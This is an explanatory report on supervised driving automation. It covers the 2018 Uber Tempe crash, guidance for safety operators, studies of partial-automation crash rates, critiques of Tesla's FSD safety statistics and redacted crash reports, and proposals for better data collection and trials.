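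| Driver, limits and emergency braking | 50% to 52% |

Chen and colleagues blame the emergency braking, which overrode the driver and braked when the car needed steering. But the command limits seem to have done at least as much harm, since in their figures the driver did worst with limits and no emergency braking. Either way, adding protection made the result worse when the driver was alert. The simulation can't show how often this would happen on a road.

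A car may also reject a command. If the added software plans a turn that needs more torque than the factory steering motor will supply, the car runs wide while the software's planned path still looks correct. The software has to compare the commands it sent with what the car did, and alert the driver if the two differ.

Added sensors can move out of position. A camera that points one degree to the side misplaces an object 100 metres ahead by 1.7 metres, or about half a lane. Uber recalibrated its sensors on a regular schedule and had last done so five days before the Tempe crash. A private owner might not think to recalibrate after replacing a windscreen.

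An override can leave it unclear who is driving. Under Uber's rule, any use of the controls handed the whole car back to the operator. With a kit, the driver may have to keep track of two systems, because pressing the brake might switch off both the added steering and the factory cruise control, or only one of them. AVSC wants operators to learn to recognise when the automation is on so that nobody is confused about who is responsible for driving.

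### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one operator aboard. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table, based on the NTSB's timeline, shows what the software made of her.

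| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
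| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

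The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and would have had to predict her crossing from her movement. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for people crossing mid-block, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered such people. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

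After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact would have happened and stopped the car in time.

### The delay before braking

The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

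When the second was up, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The software was not designed to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so the car began slowing gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's cap on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The table gives the estimated impact speed if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was about 22 metres ahead.

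| Braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's cap on the build-up | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed | About 24 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about a metre short |

The last row is a theoretical best case because brakes take time to act. A delay of 0.2 seconds would raise the impact speed to about 15 mph. Under Uber's original cap, removing the one-second delay would have made little difference. Limits that protect people from a software error can also weaken the car's response when the software is right.

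After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing only at speeds up to 25 mph at the time.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with collision warning and emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's automation was on. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to choose between braking commands from the two systems.

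Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the result is optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

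By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority in which circumstances. The conflict could therefore be solved, but Uber had tested on public roads before solving it. The NTSB accepts that Uber had technical reasons for its original decision but concludes that the decision removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

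### One operator and a phone

Uber now relied on the operator to prevent a collision. Her instructions were to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Instead, for 34% of the time that the car was moving, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

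The driver's last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. Video from the car makes this look doubtful, because the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the camera had. A police officer saw a stand-in in similar clothing from 637 feet (194 metres) away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph in a planned test.

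The operator in the Tempe crash had completed a three-week course, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award, so lack of training is not a good explanation. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the automation had switched itself off with an alert, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could respond to an alert, but in the crash itself the car gave none until 0.2 seconds before impact.

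Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A second person would certainly have noticed the operator's phone and might have seen the pedestrian.

Uber also filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. There is no evidence that anyone ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

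The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. At the time, companies could test in Arizona without applying for permission if a person was on board.

### Choosing and preparing an operator

AVSC recommends at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic offence in the previous three years, a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal record check. It also recommends candidates who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it, and who expect the system to fail.

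Trainees start in the classroom, then drive the car by hand on a closed course, including emergency manoeuvres. Next they learn how the sensors work and where each is weak. They watch the automation handle staged situations with a known outcome before moving on to fault injection, in which instructors deliberately cause a failure or create a situation that the system cannot handle. AVSC says that instructors should never inject faults on public roads, and that trainees should start there under supervision and only after passing written and practical tests.

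Ordinary drivers almost never get to practice catching faults on a closed course. But trainees there know that something will go wrong, and people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. It also takes many trials to measure an operator's reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, an operator who catches every fault in 59 trials has shown only that they catch more than about 95% of such faults under those conditions.

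Before each trip, or at least daily, operators need a briefing on the route, the weather, any road works and the system's known limits. Most importantly, they need to hear about any software changes since their last shift, which a private Tesla driver has to discover by driving.

### Shifts, crews and near misses

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, and more frequent breaks on complex routes. It concedes there is no definitive research on shift limits for this job and points employers to the rules for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews. Two hours looks long, because drivers' vigilance declined within 40 minutes in Greenlee and colleagues' simulator.

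Before the Tempe crash, Uber required operators to take a break after at most 4.5 hours of driving. Afterwards, it limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

A second crew member lets the operator keep watching the road while someone else records events. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, SAE also expects the two people to keep each other attentive. AVSC recommends two people only for early-stage testing. Yet it warns that operators must stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and failures become rarer, which is a reason to keep the second person. For mature systems, AVSC mainly proposes a camera that monitors the operator, with real-time alerts or regular reviews of the recordings.

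After the crash, Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera system to monitor the one in the driver's seat. When that person looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The report is the biggest practical difference from monitoring in a private car, where nobody else learns how often the driver looks away from the road.

Operators also need to report near misses, because crash records may reveal little. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Those records gave little sign that the software would fail to predict a pedestrian's path. AVSC wants every unplanned takeover documented and discussed after the trip, and new problems added to the next crew's briefing.

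### The two main guides

The current edition of SAE International's J3018 dates from December 2020, and AVSC's guidance dates from November 2019. The two overlap because SAE included material from AVSC's guidance in J3018. SAE's summary of J3018 shows that it has the wider scope.

| | J3018 | AVSC |
|---|---|---|
| Status | SAE recommended practice | Voluntary industry practice |
| SAE levels | 3 to 5 | 4 and 5 |
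| Subject | The operator and the road test, including routes and added equipment | Choosing, training and overseeing the operator |
| Leaves out | Levels 1 and 2, remote driving, data collection | Levels 1 to 3, the automation's own reliability |

A company testing on public roads should follow J3018, and the consortium's guide is a useful, free and detailed account of the training. Koopman considers J3018 an excellent starting point. His main criticism in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* is that it seems to assume trained operators will be effective and includes little on measuring whether they are. The Tempe crash supports this criticism, because the operator had passed her training but there was no check on what she did afterwards.

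In July 2026, SAE International introduced examinations for individual safety operators, which employers can use when hiring (*Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, 2026). A certificate can show that an operator is able to take over, but not that they will stay attentive throughout a quiet shift.

### Operators who step in early

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise a study by Chu and colleagues (2023) of how 26 safety drivers did their job in practice. The drivers often steered or braked before the car had made a mistake, and took over early when they expected trouble. They relied heavily on colleagues to learn where the system was weak. They worked this way because they had to cope with faulty software and unpredictable behaviour, and they carried much of the personal and professional risk.

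An operator who steps in early, without waiting to see whether the car will brake, is supervising well. Sharing knowledge with colleagues is also sensible, because someone who drove the route yesterday may know about a new problem before the engineers do.

But early takeovers can hide the system's faults. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Stilgoe's (2020) argument that such workarounds can conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. If an operator brakes whenever the car approaches a certain junction, the company never learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. One remedy is to record why the operator took over and replay the situation in a simulator without the takeover. Advice that operators share with each other also needs to go into the official briefing, or a new operator on another shift will have to learn it from experience.

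### An owner with a kit

Someone who installs openpilot takes on a supervisor's work without an employer's support.

| | Safety operator under the guidance | Private owner |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Driving record, assessment, drug test | A driving licence |
| Software changes | Briefing before the trip | Has to look them up |
| Practice with failures | Closed course | Probably a real failure in traffic |
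| Oversight | Crew member, camera, supervisor | Whatever the kit provides |
| Near misses | Reported to engineers | Reported if the owner chooses |
| Checking the conversion | Engineers test each connection | The kit's maker and the owner |

Neither J3018 nor the consortium's guidance applies to this owner, because both exclude partial automation. The California DMV draft treats anyone who installs autonomous technology in a car as a manufacturer, but it counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. A Level 2 kit therefore falls outside those rules too, even though its owner has as much to supervise as the driver of a factory system and more things could go wrong.

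The owner does have some advantages. A kit such as openpilot has a narrower job than Uber's test car, which had to handle turns, traffic lights and stop signs. The owner can also limit the kit to roads where it has worked well and switch it off when they are tired. Nobody requires them to keep it on or sends them to a difficult junction to collect data.

An owner can also adopt some of the professionals' habits. The first is to check whether the car's own emergency braking still works while the kit is on, which may vary by model. The next is to learn on an empty road what the brake, steering wheel and accelerator each switch off, and what comes back on by itself. Both checks are worth repeating after any update to the kit or the car.

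## Does supervised automation make driving safer?

Crash investigations show how driver assistance fails, but they don't cover the crashes it prevents. Researchers have to compare crash rates across many thousands of cars to find the overall effect. Automatic emergency braking clearly prevents crashes, but the effect of partial automation is still unsettled.

### Emergency braking

Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* reports a 2017 IIHS study in which cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had half as many rear-end crashes as the same models without them. Warning alone cut these crashes by 27%, so much of the benefit comes from braking for drivers who do not respond. In another IIHS study, braking systems that recognise pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%.

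PARTS, the carmakers' data-sharing partnership, found almost the same effect. Its study of model years 2015 to 2020 found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes, and its 2025 study again found that equipped cars were much less likely to hit the vehicle ahead.

Emergency braking is fairly easy to study because few drivers switch it off. In 2023, researchers checked more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships and found it switched on in 93%. Comparing cars with and without the feature therefore comes close to measuring its effect.

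### Partial automation in BMWs and Nissans

Owners switch partial automation on for only some trips, which makes its effect harder to isolate. The clearest evidence comes from BMW and Mini cars of model years 2013 to 2017 and the Nissan Rogue of 2017 to 2019. Buyers could choose different combinations of features, so researchers could test whether partial automation lowered crash rates beyond the reduction from emergency braking.

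IIHS (2024) summarises a 2021 comparison of insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, claims were 13% lower with warning and braking, and 25% lower with adaptive cruise control as well. BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

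In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) notes that the 25% may be due to better emergency braking rather than adaptive cruise control. The BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had emergency braking that used a camera as well as radar. On some models, this version worked at all speeds, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph.

Insurance claims include many parking bumps and do not record the type of road, so Cicchino, of IIHS, used police reports from 17 states. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She compared crash rates on motorways and similar limited-access roads, then did the same for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system.

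The table gives the crash rate with partial automation divided by the rate with crash avoidance features alone. A figure below 1 means fewer crashes, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

| Crashes compared | Limited-access roads | Limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
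| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways than Rogues without it. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where the system's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners must have lowered the crash rate there. It probably did so on motorways too, in which case ProPILOT Assist prevented less than a quarter of the motorway crashes.

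A rough correction is to divide the motorway figure by the slow-road figure. For rear-end crashes, this gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.3, with an uncertainty range of about 0.8 to 2.0. That shows no sign of a benefit, but the range is too wide for it to be good evidence of harm.

Headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark. Buyers of the optional system may also have been more careful drivers. Cicchino had each group's total mileage but not its mileage by road type, and owners who drove mostly on motorways would have had few crashes on slower roads with or without the system.

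### What these studies could have missed

The cars in these studies had early systems that required hands on the wheel, and newer systems may do better. A 2022 study of General Motors cars by Leslie and colleagues, cited by Cicchino, found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. Independent crash-rate studies of the latest systems are still lacking, and in late 2026 Mueller wrote of partial automation that "we don't know if it improves safety".

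Low use also makes any effect harder to detect. In a trial that Cicchino describes, Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Among owners of GM cars with Super Cruise, 28% never used it.

If drivers use a system for 20% of their motorway miles and it doubles their crash risk while it is on, their total motorway crash rate rises by only 20%. If it halves the risk, the total falls by 10%. The BMW result, which ranges from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, is easily compatible with a halving and only just excludes a doubling. The studies therefore leave the effect unknown rather than showing that there is none.

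Even a perfect motorway system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of US police-reported crashes were rear-end or lane-departure crashes on interstate highways. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Tesla's FSD could in principle prevent far more because it also drives in towns, where most crashes happen.

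### Tesla's miles per collision

Carmakers often describe safety as the distance driven per crash. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in 2026 gave one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD and one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of the company, reports that by November Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions.

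In this comparison, Tesla counts crashes differently for its own cars than for the US average. According to its notes on method, it calculates the US average by dividing all US vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in crashes where a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. For its own cars, it counts a major collision only if the airbags or another single-use restraint deployed. If two cars crash and one is towed, both count towards the US average, even if no airbag deployed in either.

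Cars in the US are also more than 12 years old on average, and often lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla concedes that its assumptions could make the US figure too high or too low. For instance, drivers do not report every crash to the police, which makes the US average look better than it is.

### How a useless system can look six times safer

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a system has no effect on safety. Drivers have 0.6 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.8 on other roads, and a quarter of the nation's miles are on motorways. The resulting split of miles and crashes is close to the US pattern in 2021, when interstates carried 26% of the miles but had 10% of the crashes.

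Each row of the table adds one difference between the average driver and the people using the system.

| Difference added | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| None: average driver, all roads | 1.50 | 670,000 |
| Road type: three-quarters of miles on motorways | 0.90 | 1.1 million |
| Driver age: a group that crashes 20% less | 0.72 | 1.4 million |
| Car age: newer cars that crash a third less | 0.48 | 2.1 million |
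| Definition: only the half of crashes with an airbag | 0.24 | 4.2 million |

The maker could truthfully advertise more than six times as many miles per crash, although the system did nothing.

Road type can also hide a benefit. Suppose another system prevents a quarter of crashes on every road, and owners use it for equal distances on motorways and other roads. They have 0.9 crashes per million miles with it. If three-quarters of their manual driving is on motorways, where crashes are rarer, they also have 0.9 crashes per million miles without it, so the system appears to prevent no crashes.

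A change in the mix of roads can even look like a decline in safety. Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse, and notes that the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the crash rates Tesla published for 2025, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software stayed equally safe on each kind of road.

### FSD compared with other Teslas

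A fairer comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and manually driven Teslas. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, gives North American figures for January to October 2025. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. The manually driven cars in the table all had emergency braking and other active safety features.

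| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

FSD's advantage is eightfold over the average US driver but about 2.5-fold over Teslas driven by hand. Part of that 2.5-fold advantage exists because a larger share of FSD's miles are on highways. Teslas driven by hand on the same mix of roads would have had about 0.39 crashes per million miles, which reduces the advantage to about twofold.

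That remaining gap is the strongest evidence in FSD's favour. It appears on every type of road, and with 382 major collisions under FSD, it is too large to be chance. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, darkness, traffic or construction zones, and the comparison does not adjust for the driver's age either. Tesla also limited the FSD group to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group appears to include older cars.

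*New Tesla FSD safety data*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, criticises an earlier version of Tesla's statistics. Koopman suggests that drivers probably use FSD on easier miles and take over when conditions get difficult. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes six seconds later, the crash counts against manual driving. Koopman also says a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous.

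Even if the twofold gap is real, it reflects the combined performance of the software and its human supervisor. Tesla partly credits driver monitoring and drivers who take over, so the figures do not show how safely the car would drive alone.

Tesla's European figures come from much less driving. The company claims 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five EU countries (Thai, 2026). At FSD's North American rates, that distance would produce only about eight major and two dozen minor collisions.

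An older Tesla statistic had a similar weakness, because drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall, who adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for highway driving and found a much smaller difference than Tesla had published.

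### What US crash reports can show

Since July 2021, a federal order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. According to the NTSB, a crash qualifies if it involves any of the following:

- a death or a trip to hospital
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needs towing

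By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers had filed 99 and 60, and nine had filed fewer than ten each.

These counts do not show that Teslas crash more often, because the order does not collect the miles driven with automation on. Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically, which is how Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's data system did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, so Ford had to learn of most crashes from someone else.

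Automatic reporting is probably not the whole explanation. Without those 83%, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, four times as many as any other carmaker. Its owners may drive many more miles with automation on, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

The national data are probably incomplete, as the NTSB warns, but the reports still help identify patterns, such as repeated crashes in glare, that NHTSA can investigate. They cannot be used to rank carmakers by safety or to determine whether crashes per mile are increasing.

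### Redacted reports and fatal crashes

Tesla's crash reports contain less public information than its competitors'. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its reports. It also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating conditions, calling all of this confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

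Without the software version, the public cannot tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD. Lambert has been identifying individual crashes by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, vehicle, road and time, with police statements and local news.

The best-documented match is a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026, in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and hit an oncoming vehicle, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's federal report gives the automation's status as "Verified Engaged". Under the 30-second rule, that status does not establish that the system was steering when the car left its lane.

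Lambert made similar matches for a car that left an Alabama highway (*Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*, 2026) and one that ran a stop sign in New Jersey (*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla with driver assistance on was stopped in a live traffic lane. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches.

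The monthly total is also rising. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported a record 236 crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Lambert accepts that the high count is not necessarily a problem, because Tesla owners probably drive more miles with automation than anyone else. The redactions are a more serious problem because they prevent outsiders from telling software failures from driver mistakes.

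### What cars have to record

Nearly all new US cars have an event data recorder, which saves basic information such as speed around the time of a crash. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised its frequency from 2 to 10 readings a second. But federal rules still do not require the recorder to save whether partial automation was on.

After the two Ford crashes of 2024, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established this without Ford's help. Ford itself had to get a special tool from a supplier to read the driver monitoring module. Neither car recorded whether its optional speed-limit function was on.

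The European Union has stricter rules, which require recorders to save the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. They have applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. They cover both parts of partial automation, adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, though they do not name partial automation itself. So an investigator in Europe should be able to tell whether the system was on even if the maker does not cooperate.

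In 2017 the NTSB recommended similar records for the United States. The Department of Transportation planned a first step towards such a rule in 2024, but NHTSA dropped it in 2025. In 2026 the NTSB closed its old recommendations as unacceptably handled and replaced them with two more specific ones for new cars with partial automation:

- **Recording.** The car should save whether each system was available and on, whether it refused to start, what alerts it gave and any faults.
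- **Notification.** The car should automatically tell its maker about any crash that the federal order covers.

These changes would make the crash count more complete and each report more informative. But neither of the new recommendations includes the number of miles driven with the system on, which the NTSB had also asked NHTSA to collect in 2017.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need to record when the system was on and how many miles were driven on each type of road, and to compare similar drivers in similar cars. Researchers could compare the same person driving the same car on the same roads with and without automation, in similar light and weather. They should also include crashes that happen shortly after the driver takes over in the system's crash count, using a window closer to 30 seconds than to five.

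A randomised trial would avoid the problem that drivers choose when to use automation. Carmakers already sell these systems by subscription and can switch them on remotely, so a carmaker could give a free year to a random half of the owners who do not subscribe. Researchers would compare all the crashes in each half, whether or not the system was on. Random assignment would balance the drivers' ages, habits and roads across the two halves, and a year would give drivers time to become complacent.

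The trial would have to be large. Suppose the cars have 0.5 major collisions per million miles, about the rate for manually driven Teslas, and the system prevents 20% of collisions while it is on. If drivers used it all the time, each half of the trial would need about 700 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If they used it for 40% of their miles, the overall reduction would shrink to 8%, and each half would need about 4.7 billion miles, or about 390,000 cars driven 12,000 miles each for a year.

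Few carmakers could run a trial of that size, but Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States. Measuring the effect on deaths would take far longer, because fatal crashes are much rarer.

Even without a trial, mileage data would help. Waymo voluntarily publishes how far its driverless taxis travel, and an IIHS study that Mueller describes used that data to compare them with human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. That result does not apply to supervised cars, but researchers could attempt a similar comparison for them if carmakers published miles by road type and left their crash reports unredacted.
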